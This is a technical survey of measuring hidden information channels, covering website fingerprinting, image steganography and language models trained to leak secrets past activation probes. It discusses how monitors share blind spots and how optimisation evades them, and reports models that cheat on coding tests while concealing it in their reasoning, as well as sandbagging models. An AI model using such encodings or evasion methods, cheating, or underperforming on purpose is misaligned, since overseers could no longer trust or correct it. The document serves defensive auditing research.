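Research on website fingerprinting shows that the accuracy of a particular attack can be misleading. The Tor network encrypts web traffic and hides its destination, but an eavesdropper can still observe the number, direction and timing of data packets, and a classifier can often identify the website from these. Defences add dummy packets or delay real ones, and researchers usually judged a defence by how much it reduced the accuracy of known attacks.

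*Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (Li, Guo and Hopper, 2017) compared that accuracy with an estimate of leakage in bits. The comparison used 94 websites, so an attacker could learn at most 6.55 bits. The classifier and the estimator started from the same set of traffic features.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| BuFLO, 60-second minimum | 7.4% | 4.56 bits |
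| BuFLO, 40-second minimum | 9.4% | 5.57 bits |
| Tamaraw, lightest padding | 9.7% | 3.26 bits |
| WTF-PAD | 34.0% | about 6.4 bits |
| Supersequence, one setting | 53.2% | about 5.6 bits |

The attack is least accurate against the first version of BuFLO, yet that version leaks 1.3 bits more than Tamaraw. The attack is also much less accurate against WTF-PAD than against Supersequence, although WTF-PAD leaks more.

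Accuracy treats all wrong guesses alike, but an attacker who always narrows the choice to two websites learns far more than one who guesses blindly. Li and colleagues prove that with n websites and an accuracy of α, the possible values for the information in the classifier's guesses span a range of

(1 − α) · log₂(n − 1)

bits. With 100 websites and 95% accuracy, the range is only 0.33 bits wide. With 5% accuracy, the leakage could be anywhere from 0.06 to 6.36 bits.

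The history of WTF-PAD supports the higher leakage figure. Its designers tested four classifiers, and the best reached 26% accuracy. Li and colleagues reached 34% by giving one of these classifiers more features, and they report that a later attack reached 90%.

Their estimates still need some caution. The method, WeFDE, models the probability distribution of 3,043 traffic features. To make this feasible, it keeps only the most informative features and treats groups of them as independent for any given website. If the groups overlap, the method may count the same information twice. Resampling gave narrow confidence intervals, but it can't reveal errors in the model itself. One result suggests that such errors exist. The estimated leakage was 3.26 bits for the number of outgoing packets and 3.45 bits for the same number after rounding. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that rounding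 helps an attacker. Rounding can make a classifier's task easier, but it can't add information, so the errors in the two estimates must total at least 0.19 bits.

Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, tried to bound the error of every attack that uses a given set of features. For L equally likely websites and a nearest-neighbour error of R_NN, the bound is

R* ≥ ((L − 1) / L) · (1 − √(1 − (L / (L − 1)) · R_NN)).

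On 100 web pages with 90 visits each, the lower bound on the error was 6.2% without a defence, 48.6% with WTF-PAD, 56.9% with BuFLO and 69.0% with Tamaraw. The WTF-PAD bound corresponds to a nearest-neighbour error of about 73% and implies that no attack using these features can exceed 51.4% accuracy.

The later attack with 90% accuracy far exceeded this limit. It may have used other features, or the websites may have been easier to tell apart. The bound may also have been too high, since it is guaranteed only for an infinite sample and was still falling slowly as Cherubin added data. He had observed that features had barely improved in three years and inferred that lowering the bounds much might be difficult. In principle, the complete traffic record would give a bound that doesn't depend on the choice of features, but estimates from complete records converged too slowly to be useful.

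Leakage figures for single features are even less conclusive, because features can reveal much more together than separately. *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021) used WeFDE to evaluate a defence called Dolos and found that no hand-crafted feature leaked more than 1.7 bits. In Li and colleagues' data on 100 undefended websites, no single feature leaked more than 3.45 bits, but some categories of features leaked 6.63 of the possible 6.64.

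### After an estimator has guided training

Li and colleagues suggest that designers could use WeFDE to decide which features to hide. The estimator would then be an optimisation target, and Goodhart's law would apply to it as it does to a detector. Training to lower the estimate favours both models that leak less and models whose leakage the estimator underestimates, so the estimate will probably be too low after training.

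Romanelli and Palamidessi split the estimation error into two parts. If f is the fitted decoder, V(f) its true expected gain and V̂(f) its measured gain, then

|V_g − V̂(f)| ≤ (V_g − V(f)) + |V(f) − V̂(f)|.

The last term is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the overseer tests the decoder on n fresh outputs. Testing on fresh outputs also corrects for any overfitting to the original sample. The other term is the gap between this decoder and the best possible one, which fresh test data do not change.

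Suppose the best possible decoder could read a one-bit payload correctly 95% of the time. Developers penalise the model whenever their own decoder reads the bit correctly, until that decoder's accuracy on the training prompts falls to 50%. Its accuracy on fresh prompts is 54%, because the model had partly adapted to the training prompts. The developers then train a new decoder of the same type on the finished model's outputs, and it reaches 65%. Elazar and Goldberg found this kind of gap between their adversary and their attacker. If both decoders read only the words and the rest of the signal is in the formatting, no number of fresh outputs will raise the accuracy to 95%.

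Choosing the model with the lowest estimate favours estimates that are too low by chance, as with the 20 checkpoints. This can make an upper limit wrong, although a lower bound that is too low is still correct. For a fixed list of candidates, the overseer can correct for this by requiring a higher confidence level for each. With 100 candidates and the binary channel of Stefani and colleagues, the allowance for sampling error in the estimated probabilities grows by only about a third. Training adjusts the model continually, so there is no such list, and the overseer needs new samples from the finished model. Even then, an upper limit covers only the features that the overseer recorded.

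## Fresh and stronger detectors

When a model has been optimised against one detector, the obvious remedy is to test the finished model with another that was held out. If the held-out detector flags payload-carrying outputs well above its false-alarm rate, those outputs contain a signal that the first detector misses. If it flags almost nothing, the channel may be closed, or both detectors may miss the same signal. Detectors that differ more are less likely to miss the same signal.

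As with the twenty synonyms, neither result gives a number of bits.

### Image steganography

Researchers who hide messages in digital images faced this problem long before language models. A simple method called LSB matching raises or lowers pixel values by one so that the last bit of each value carries part of the message. Detectors look for the traces this leaves in statistical features, such as how neighbouring pixels vary together. *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*, published in 2010, introduced a scheme called HUGO, which minimises changes to the features that detectors used at the time. On a standard image collection, HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security, so the same detection score could correspond to very different payloads.

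HUGO's model of an image has more than ten million features. The paper argues that so many features may be a problem for detectors but are acceptable for senders. A likely reason is that a detector has to learn each feature's normal behaviour from a limited number of images, while the sender only has to avoid changing the feature.

The organisers of a public contest, BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), then invited other researchers to detect HUGO. The winning team used large new sets of features and classified about 80% of the test images correctly. Since roughly half of the images carried a payload, the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and payload-carrying images must have been at least about 0.6. HUGO's images were therefore still far from matching ordinary images, although HUGO did well on the features it was designed to preserve.

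Jan Kodovský, Jessica Fridrich and Vojtěch Holub concluded in *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to Incomplete Cover Model* (2011) that any set of features describes ordinary images incompletely, and that a scheme fitted too closely to one set can become easier to detect with features outside it. Optimising a scheme against one detector can therefore help an overseer who has a second detector that uses those other features.

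The BOSS contestants also knew the hiding algorithm and could produce as many payload-carrying examples as they wanted. The overseer of a language model usually doesn't know how the model encodes information, or whether it does so at all, and so can't train a detector this way.

### Degrees of independence

A second detector can differ from the first in several ways, listed here roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

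| What is new | What it can expose | What both detectors may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Weaknesses of one particular trained detector | Patterns that this type of detector can't learn |
| Architecture | Patterns too complex for the first type | Anything that the shared features leave out |
| Features | Signals that the first set of features discards | Payloads that don't show up on the test inputs |
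| Data | Concealment that works only on familiar inputs | Anything outside the shared kind of access |
| Access | Signals in output probabilities or activations that the text alone doesn't reveal | Codes that are too hard to learn without the key |

Retraining a detector from a new seed is sometimes enough to find what the original misses. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers had the same design as the adversary used in training, yet they recovered information that the adversary had stopped finding. But a negative result from a detector that differs only in its seed provides the weakest assurance, because a second linear detector can't compare two synonyms any more than the first could.

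Access to output probabilities mainly reduces the number of samples an overseer needs. Suppose a model uses a certain word 50% of the time with one secret in its prompt and 55% of the time with another. An overseer who sees only the texts needs about 2,150 for each secret to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. An overseer who sees the probabilities can tell them apart after one run with each. Access to activations can also reveal a secret that the model has represented but not yet expressed.

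The ranking is only approximate. In Ravfogel and colleagues' work on word vectors, a small neural network recovered nearly all the information that a method had hidden from one kind of decoder, so a new architecture was enough. In more recent work on language models, a new architecture failed, but new data restored detection with the old probes.

### Probes that share their inputs

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) continued the work of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* in *Now You (Still) See Me*. They trained five open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to leak a secret from the prompt. Each secret was four printable characters, written as 32 bits, and each token of the model's 32-token answer carried one bit.

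The researchers looked for the leak with two types of probe on the models' activations, a linear probe and a neural network with one hidden layer. Each predicted a numerical representation of the secret. The score was the average similarity between the prediction and the true representation, and a model layer counted as suspicious if its score exceeded the 95th percentile for the original model.

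Models optimised against the linear probes also evaded the neural network detector, which was not used in their training. A receiver with the code could still recover 58% to 79% of the secrets exactly.

The neural network was a held-out detector by the definition used here, but it was not very independent of the linear probe. Both used the same layers, compressed to 256 numbers by the same procedure, and both predicted the same target. Neither could use information lost in the compression. They differed only in how they turned the 256 numbers into a prediction, which corresponds to the second row of the table, a new architecture.

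The verdict also depends on a strict rule. Westphal and colleagues flagged a model only if every layer they tracked (four by default) was suspicious, so "escaped" means that at least one layer looked normal. If the layers' false alarms were independent, this rule would wrongly flag the original model about six times in a million. Flagging a model when any of the four layers was suspicious would raise that rate to about 19%, or at most 20% if the false alarms were not independent. An overseer could also raise each layer's threshold to the 98.75th percentile and flag a model if any layer exceeded it, which would keep the overall rate at or below 5%. Westphal and colleagues chose the strict rule to avoid false alarms, but it makes the absence of a flag weaker evidence than usual.

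The final layer is especially worth checking because its activations largely determine which token the model writes. If the text contains the secret, those activations must contain it too. A normal score at an early layer may only mean that the model has not yet retrieved the secret.

### From bit accuracy to bits

For Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, the receiver read 98.7% of individual bits correctly on new prompts with new secrets. There are 95 printable characters, so four of them can form 95⁴ = 81,450,625 different secrets. If all are equally likely, a secret holds

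log₂ 95⁴ ≈ 26.3 bits.

After decoding, the receiver would know the whole secret if someone pointed out which of the 32 positions were wrong. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most the uncertainty about the errors. With an error rate of 1.3%, that is at most

32 · h(0.013) ≈ 3.2 bits,

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The limit holds even if errors tend to occur together or are more common at some positions, since both make the pattern of errors easier to predict. Each answer therefore carries at least

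26.3 − 3.2 ≈ 23.1 bits,

or about 0.7 bits per token.

An answer can reveal at most 26.3 bits about the secret, because that is all the information the secret contains. Its 32 positions are not independent random bits. For example, the first bit of every printable character is always 0, so a receiver who gets it right has learned nothing. Subtracting the 3.2 bits from 32 would therefore give an impossible result of 28.8 bits.

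Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 17.5 bits when applied only to the share of secrets recovered exactly (70.1%). Bit accuracy gives a tighter bound because it also counts partly correct recoveries.

The same calculation compares each of the five models before and after its developers optimised it against the linear probes. After optimisation, neither probe flagged any of the models.

| Model | Secrets recovered exactly | Payload per answer, at least | Probes that flagged it beforehand |
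|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% → 70.1% | 19.7 → 23.1 bits | Both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% → 72.7% | 20.7 → 23.3 bits | Linear only |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% → 79.2% | 21.1 → 23.9 bits | Both |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% → 68.3% | 21.4 → 22.9 bits | Neural network only |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% → 58.2% | 19.7 → 22.1 bits | Both |

Detection fell to zero while the receiver gained more from every model, so a smaller payload didn't cause the drop. Part of the gain probably comes from longer training, because the researchers had stopped the first stage early, so it doesn't prove that concealment made the code more efficient.

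The last column slightly weakens the finding about held-out detectors. The neural network had never flagged Llama-3.1-8B, so its later failure to flag that model is no evidence that concealment carried over from one type of probe to another. The other four models provide that evidence, though Phi-4-14B is a partial exception because a very wide neural network did flag it. Widening the network made little difference for the rest.

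### Restricting the wording of prompts

Westphal and colleagues restored detection by changing the test prompts while keeping the same type of probe. They used prompts of the form "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", which vary in topic but not in phrasing. Each test used 2,000 prompts with fresh secrets. The researchers raised the number that followed the template from 250 to 2,000 in steps of 250, and the rest were ordinary, varied prompts. At each step they trained new probes and compared the scores with those of the original model on the same prompts.

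The probes predicted the secrets better as more prompts followed the template. All five models eventually scored clearly above the originals with both the linear probe and the neural network.

The channel still worked on these prompts. If the template had stopped the models from sending anything, the test would have compared two empty channels. For Qwen3-8B, bit accuracy stayed at 98.7% and exact recovery was 69.2%, so each answer still carried at least 23 bits. The largest change was in Phi-4-14B, whose exact recovery fell from 58.2% to 52.3%.

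The restriction can also go too far. In a further test, the researchers kept the prompt the same and changed only the secret. The probes then recovered a lot of information about the secret even from the original models, which weren't leaking anything. Every difference in the activations came from the secret, so a probe could pick up the ordinary traces of a model processing its prompt. Varying the topic keeps enough other differences in the activations to make the comparison with the original model useful.

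### Why the theory predicts this

The explanation simplifies by dividing a model's activations into two parts: R, which reflects what the model is going to say, and N, which reflects only how the user phrased the prompt. Because the secret is random, N by itself contains no information about it.

For the model to look innocent, R must have the same distribution as in the original model, whatever the secret is. R then contains no information about the secret either, once the content C is fixed. But the answer depends only on R and N, and it reveals the secret S with at most δ bits of uncertainty. The information must therefore appear only when R and N are combined. Westphal and colleagues prove that the amount that appears in this way is at least

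H(S | C) − δ.

Information theorists call this synergy. The earlier code in which the payload was whether two synonym choices matched is an example.

A one-bit example shows how a fixed prompt template can expose a secret to a simple probe. Suppose the secret bit is s, and the phrasing of the prompt determines another bit, n, which is 0 half the time. The model stores r, which is 0 if s and n are equal and 1 if they differ. Across varied prompts, r is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of s, so a probe that reads only r can't predict s better than chance. A fixed template holds n constant, so r always equals s or always equals its opposite, and even the simplest probe can recover s.

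If only some prompts follow the template, the probe succeeds on those and guesses on the others. Its accuracy would be 62.5% if 500 of 2,000 prompts followed the template, and 75% if 1,000 did. This toy model reproduces the gradual increase the researchers observed.

A second theorem covers the general case. Let η be the most uncertainty that remains about N once R and C are known. If someone who knows all of R still can't determine the secret, it must be because they lack either N or the last δ bits. Their uncertainty about the secret is therefore at most η + δ, which gives

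I(S; R | C) ≥ H(S | C) − η − δ.

For Qwen3-8B, H(S | C) is 26.3 bits if the secret is independent of the content, and δ is at most 3.2 bits. R must therefore contain information about the secret whenever η is below 23.1 bits. If the template left η at 5 bits, for instance, R would have to carry at least 18 bits about the secret. With free wording, η can easily exceed 23.1 bits, which takes only about nine million equally likely phrasings, and the theorem then gives no positive lower bound on that information.

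The phrasing acts much like a one-time key, and by fixing it the overseer takes most of the key away.

The theorem guarantees that R contains the information, but not that a particular probe can read it. The experiment showed that the same probes worked again, which the theory made more likely but did not ensure.

The theory also leaves out sampling. The models generated tokens partly at random, and each token influences later activations. A fixed template doesn't restrict this variation, so a model might use its own earlier words in place of the user's phrasing.

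The result also has a simpler possible explanation. The models had learned to escape the probes on varied prompts, and this concealment may not have carried over to the template prompts because they were unfamiliar. Testing the models on unfamiliar prompts with free wording would separate the two explanations. If detection returned there too, novelty would be enough to explain the result. Westphal and colleagues report no such test. The template is useful to an overseer under either explanation, but only the theory gives a reason to expect it to keep working after developers have trained on such prompts.

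As in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, the false-alarm rate for models fine-tuned for an innocent purpose is unknown. Westphal and colleagues also studied only one kind of attack, and they caution that their restored detection may not work against others.

### Raising the detection rate through training

Developers might also train a model to be easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by rewarding chains of thought that are informative about the final output. They targeted the mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output.

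To estimate it, they sample several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with its output. They then ask how much more probable an output is after its own chain of thought than after an average one:

log p(o | x, z) − log [average of p(o | x, z′) over all sampled z′].

Suppose there are four samples, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the score is log₂(0.8 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. With four samples, the score cannot exceed 2 bits. The method divides the score by the output's length and concentrates on the least informative chains of thought.

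Mutual information doesn't distinguish plain English from a private code. A model could earn the reward by using "first" to signal one kind of answer and "to begin" to signal another. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the model changes which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages new private meanings. But the penalty measures change from the starting model, so it helps preserve any private code that model already uses.

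The experiment most relevant to covert channels started with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that had already learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it in its chain of thought. Its programs passed the tests it could see but often failed hidden ones. A monitor read only the chain of thought and tried to identify the cheating.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Genuinely correct programs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
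|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Before training, the monitor flagged honest programs more often than dishonest ones. After training with both the reward and the penalty, it caught 37.4% of the cheating (standard error 7.2 points) with few false alarms. The figures after training are averages over three to five runs.

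Without the penalty, the detection rate was higher still, but so was the false-alarm rate. The gap between the two rates, which bounds the total variation distance, was almost the same, at 34 points without the penalty and 33.5 with it. The detection rate was higher mostly because the monitor raised the alarm more readily, not because the chains of thought separated honest from dishonest programs more clearly.

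A rising detection rate after such training still provides some information. Anwar and colleagues gave the model no feedback from any monitor during this stage, so the training did not reward it for scoring well with the monitor they used for evaluation. They identified cheating programs with hidden tests, which don't depend on the chain of thought. The monitor would be less independent of the training if developers used its detection rate to choose the strength of the penalty or the best of several runs.

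However, the detection rate no longer describes the same behaviour. The starting model cheated in 863 of 1,000 programs, of which the monitor caught about 12 and missed 851. The trained model cheated in 266, of which the monitor caught about 99 and missed 167. Missed cheating fell by four fifths, mostly because the model cheated less. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which a model continues as before but discloses its strategy, from "replacement", in which it switches to other behaviour. Replacement can raise the detection rate even if the model never discloses a concealed strategy. If the model drops the cheating it hid best, the remaining cheating will be easier to detect on average.

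It is therefore better to report the number of missed cases alongside the rate. Even that number covers only spontaneous cheating. A model might have learned to write chains of thought that look open while keeping the ability to conceal its reasoning when it has a reason to. Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can rule out this risk. In a separate experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they found no meaningful improvement in the model's ability to control its chain of thought after accounting for length, which is mildly reassuring.

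In that experiment, the researchers first trained the model to reason more briefly, which lowered the score another model gave its chains of thought for completeness and clarity. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost score on a set of science questions, but as a side effect it gave up about 20% of the token savings. Longer reasoning is easier to follow, but it also has more room for a payload.

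The trained detection rate therefore measures how openly the model now reveals one kind of misbehaviour. It is not an upper bound on covert capacity, because a chain of thought can be perfectly informative about the output and still carry a hidden message in its choice of words.

### Combining detectors against a sender that adapts

One response to blind spots is to use several kinds of detector at once. In the paper on colluding agents, Ghanem proposes combining five signals:

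- statistical dependence between what agents write and who benefits
- whether outcomes change when someone shuffles the agents' identities
- shifts in the frequency of words and phrases
- the timing of messages
- patterns in the use of tools

A sender would have to suppress all five signals at once. This is much better than five versions of one test, because a code that leaves word frequencies intact may still show up in the timing. But Ghanem acknowledges that the signals share a weakness, since an agent can send information by choosing which of several true things to mention, and this leaves few traces in any of the surface statistics. Statistical dependence on the outcome could still reveal it, but only over many rounds.

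Ghanem proposes a more demanding test than the usual one. The sender would be shown how the detector works and could revise its code over up to eight rounds, while Ghanem measured how quickly detection deteriorated. Ghanem would keep the samples used to set the detector's false-alarm rate secret, and would never test the detector on a code it had trained on. There are no results from this test yet.

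Such a test would give auditors a lower bound on undetected capacity, not the upper bound Ghanem suggests. If the simulated sender gets half a bit per round past the detector, then at least half a bit can pass, and a more skilful sender might manage more.

Detectors often see only part of the traffic as well. If a monitor sees a share ρ of the messages, and each provides independent evidence, Ghanem's bound on the detection rate becomes

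false-alarm rate + √(ρε / 2),

where ε is the divergence of the complete traffic from the cover. In the earlier example with a hundred messages, the limit falls from 51% to 26% if the monitor sees only a quarter of them. Independence matters here. If every message contains the same giveaway, a quarter of them reveal as much as all of them, and the formula makes the monitor look weaker than it is.

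The plan uses a probe with access to the agents' activations to set an upper limit on what detectors without it could achieve. But in Westphal and colleagues' experiments, a receiver with only the text and the code recovered at least 22 bits from models that the activation probes had failed to flag. More access raises the limit for the best possible detector, but a particular probe may fall far short of that limit.

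### When detectors agree

Suppose half of all texts carry a payload. Five detectors each flag 60% of those texts and 5% of clean ones. A text that passes one detector still has a 30% chance of carrying a payload. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, a text that passes all five has only a 1.3% chance.

Now suppose that 30% of the payload-carrying texts fall into a blind spot shared by all five detectors, which flag these texts no more often than clean ones. Each detector still flags 60% of payload-carrying texts overall, so its individual test results are the same as before. But a text that passes the first detector has a 30% chance of carrying a payload, and passing the other four lowers that chance only to 23%. A hundred more detectors with the same blind spot would not lower it further.

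Training against any one of these detectors makes the problem worse, because it rewards the model for moving its payload to where that detector can't find it, and some of those places will be in the shared blind spot. If all of the payload ends up there, a text that passes all five detectors still has a 50% chance of carrying one, which is the base rate. Their agreement is then no evidence that the text is clean, even though four of them weren't used in training.

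An overseer can estimate how much detectors' blind spots overlap by testing them on texts with known payloads. If two detectors each miss 400 of 1,000 such texts, and their misses are independent, both should miss about 160 of the same texts. If both miss the same 350, the second detector adds very little. The estimate holds only for the kinds of code in the test, and the overseer would have to repeat the test after training, since training may change which texts the detectors miss.

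Two detectors that rely on the same wrong assumptions about ordinary text will also raise false alarms together. Both of Westphal and colleagues' probes use the original model as their baseline, so a fine-tuned model with unusual activations but no hidden message might trigger both. A second alarm is much stronger evidence if it comes from a detector with a different baseline, and stronger still if someone can then read the message.

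## Encodings elicited on purpose

In elicitation, investigators set up a hidden channel on purpose to be sure that someone can read the message. They prompt or train a sender to hide a payload they have chosen, under the same conditions as the model they are auditing. A receiver who knows the encoding then tries to read the payload, and the investigators count the bits the receiver recovers.

As with a trained decoder, the number of bits recovered is a lower bound on covert capacity. If the answers must also pass the optimised detector, it is a lower bound on the capacity that can get past that detector. Either bound describes only what a sender could transmit. The audited model may be sending nothing, or it may use another encoding that carries more.

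If a separate program picks the words, the experiment shows only that the text has room for the payload. To measure the model's own ability to encode, investigators have to use that model as the sender, without help it would lack in practice.

### Hidden bits per answer

The method comes from Roger and Greenblatt. They drew random bit strings, had an encoder hide each one in an answer to an ordinary question, and had a decoder try to recover the string. A separate model judged answer quality, because training would probably eliminate an encoding that made the answers much worse. The questions were 256 general instructions and 254 maths problems.

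Roger and Greenblatt expected that training strong encoders would be expensive and might miss good strategies, so they built theirs from programs and prompts. The four prompt-based encodings could carry between 4 and 30 bits per answer. Llama 2's answers to the general instructions had an average entropy of 783 bits, so the text could in theory carry far more than these encodings did.

Roger and Greenblatt presented their main result, that fewer than 3 bits per kilobyte survived paraphrasing, as an upper bound. This assumes that no language model could use a better encoding than the ones they built. In favour of the assumption, programs can do long calculations and rely on secrets agreed in advance, and researchers can spend hundreds of hours on experiments. But Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that an advanced model might find encodings based on regularities of language that humans have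 overlooked. Without the assumption, the number of bits that survived is only a lower bound on what a model could get past the paraphraser.

A model trained for the purpose can send far more than their prompted encoders, at least when nobody paraphrases the text. In the 2026 workshop paper *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, researchers trained a model to hide random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, so a secret takes about 71 tokens. The receiver got 12.8% of the bits wrong. By the calculation used earlier for bit errors, the information that arrives is at least

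128 · (1 − h(0.128)) ≈ 57 bits

per secret. If 1.8 is the rate at which the model writes bits, about 0.8 bits per token arrive. That is still nearly twice the longest prompted message of 2023, in much less text.

The researchers aimed for perfectly secure steganography but did not quite achieve it. A classifier that saw only features of the text reached an AUC of 0.62, and one that saw the model's output probabilities reached 1.00. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random payload-carrying text higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, so an AUC of 0.62 implies a TV of at least about 0.13.

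An overseer with access to those probabilities could therefore catch this model but, like the BOSS contestants, would need examples of payload-carrying output to train on.

### Models without special training

Measured capacity is much lower when investigators only prompt ordinary models. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that models couldn't pass even short messages under standard conditions without a monitor noticing. They could do so when the researchers gave them an unmonitored scratchpad and let them agree on an encoding in advance. The lower bound therefore depends heavily on this help, and an auditor has to decide how much of it the audited model would have. For instance, two copies of a model might arrive at the same encoding without discussing it.

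*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, by Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, similarly found that models showed only rudimentary abilities on their own but could hide much more when the researchers explained how.

Both studies date from 2025, and "Early Signs" tested models that do not reason at length before answering. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models, some of them newer. Each had to hide a known sequence of digits in an answer to an unrelated question, and a program given the encoding read the digits back. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.5, which transmitted every sequence of eight single digits without error. A monitor given no hint about the encoding missed nearly all of these messages.

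Karpov's sequences were arithmetic progressions, such as 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. Only three rising progressions of eight terms fit between 0 and 9, so even a perfect score establishes a payload of only about 1.6 bits, compared with 26.6 bits for eight random digits. Opus 4.5 did worse on four single digits, with 77% of the sequences intact, perhaps because four-term progressions can also rise in steps of two or three. The experiment does show that the model can control eight places in a text at once. It could perhaps send 26.6 bits that way, but Karpov would have to use random digits to establish this. Performance fell quickly with longer sequences that included numbers of several digits. At 16 digits, the best model got 4% of the sequences through intact.

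Karpov also tested hidden reasoning, in which the model has to work out the payload as it writes. He chose problems that models could solve with open reasoning but usually not without it. To count as a success, a model had to get the hidden answer right and avoid detection on a problem that it couldn't solve either directly or after writing meaningless filler. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the success rate never exceeded 11% and was zero in most. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with filler that it failed to solve covertly, and it covertly solved none that it had failed to solve with filler.

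### Errors in counting

The number of messages successfully decoded depends on both the sender's skill and the receiver's. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking a model to decode each text and also having a program check whether the text contained its message. Three small commercial models wrote 7,200 texts under six sets of instructions. In 168 of these texts, the program reconstructed a message that the receiving model had missed.

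The number of messages recovered can depend heavily on the receiver. On the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. With instructions, Claude Haiku did much better. On another set of 72 texts, it went from 5 messages to 57 when the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. Since capacity assumes a receiver who knows the encoding, investigators should report the result for the best receiver they have.

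A receiver can also appear to read more than it does. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts. Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the new one in four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly reading the text. It probably recognised most of a word and corrected the rest. In one example, the researchers changed "me" to "ne" and the receiver still read "me". Counting 4.7 bits for every letter, as if all 26 were equally likely, would then attribute to the channel information that came from the receiver's knowledge of English. Random payloads avoid this because they contain no familiar words to complete.

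### Calibrating the whole procedure

Elicited encodings are also useful for testing other measurements. Investigators can plant channels of known size in a set of models, mix these with models that have no channel, and give them all to auditors who don't know which is which. The auditors run their whole procedure, and the investigators report the smallest channel it finds reliably. The models without a channel are essential, because a procedure that reported 10 bits for every model would otherwise appear to detect every channel.

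Suppose the investigators plant 30 channels of 10 bits and the auditors find them all. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses is

(1 − p)³⁰,

which drops below 5% once p exceeds 9.5%. The investigators can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 10%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 15%. To get it down to 1%, the auditors would have to find 299 channels out of 299. If they also miss 8 of 30 channels of 5 bits, then 10 bits is the smallest tested size that the procedure finds reliably.

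This limit applies only to the family of channels the investigators sampled. Testing thirty models that use the same encoding with different random seeds provides no information about the miss rate for another encoding.

The family should include channels that have gone through the same training against the detector as the audited model. For example, Westphal and colleagues' five leaking models escaped both probes only after optimisation, so calibration on the earlier versions would have given a perfect score. The probes missed all five later versions, which implies a miss rate of at least 55% with 95% confidence.

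Auditors who adjust their procedure until it finds every planted channel will overfit it to those channels, so they need new ones for the final test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny having them. They set aside 12 of these models for developing tools, and had an automated investigator try to identify each behaviour with various tools.

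These behaviours aren't covert channels, but two of the findings probably apply to covert channels too. Some tools that uncovered good evidence when tested separately didn't improve the investigator's results, because the investigator used them too little or misread their output. Calibration therefore has to cover the whole procedure, not just its parts. Success also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool identified over 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents that described the behaviour. It helped much less in models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models also received the stronger training against confessing.

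*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test in which one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits. A second team had 160 hours of working time to tell them apart. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

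Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate error rates from so few models. Even if the second team had caught both sandbaggers, the formula above would have allowed a miss rate of up to 78%.

### When elicitation fails

A channel may have a high capacity even if no bits arrive, because the investigators may not have tried hard enough to elicit an encoding or the model may be holding back. Some of Karpov's low scores clearly reflect unwillingness. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers and dropped out of the main reasoning test. The GPT-5 models scored lower than the older GPT-4.1, but they also refused more often.

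Training can also fail by chance. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to use their 18 stock sentences in a task that required working out a user's political views. Over six runs, the model's answers matched those views 80% of the time on average, compared with 54% for a model trained to answer directly. A randomly chosen opening sentence gave no improvement, so the gain came from the hidden information. But in two of the six runs, the model never learned to use the encoding accurately. An investigator who had done only one of those two runs might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the encoding.

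Eliciting an ability is harder when the model holds back. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether elicitation would reveal abilities they had deliberately hidden. Their password-locked models perform well only if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is there, then try to elicit it without the password.

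On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single correct example usually restored most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, needed no demonstrations but was less reliable. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, while prompting was unreliable.

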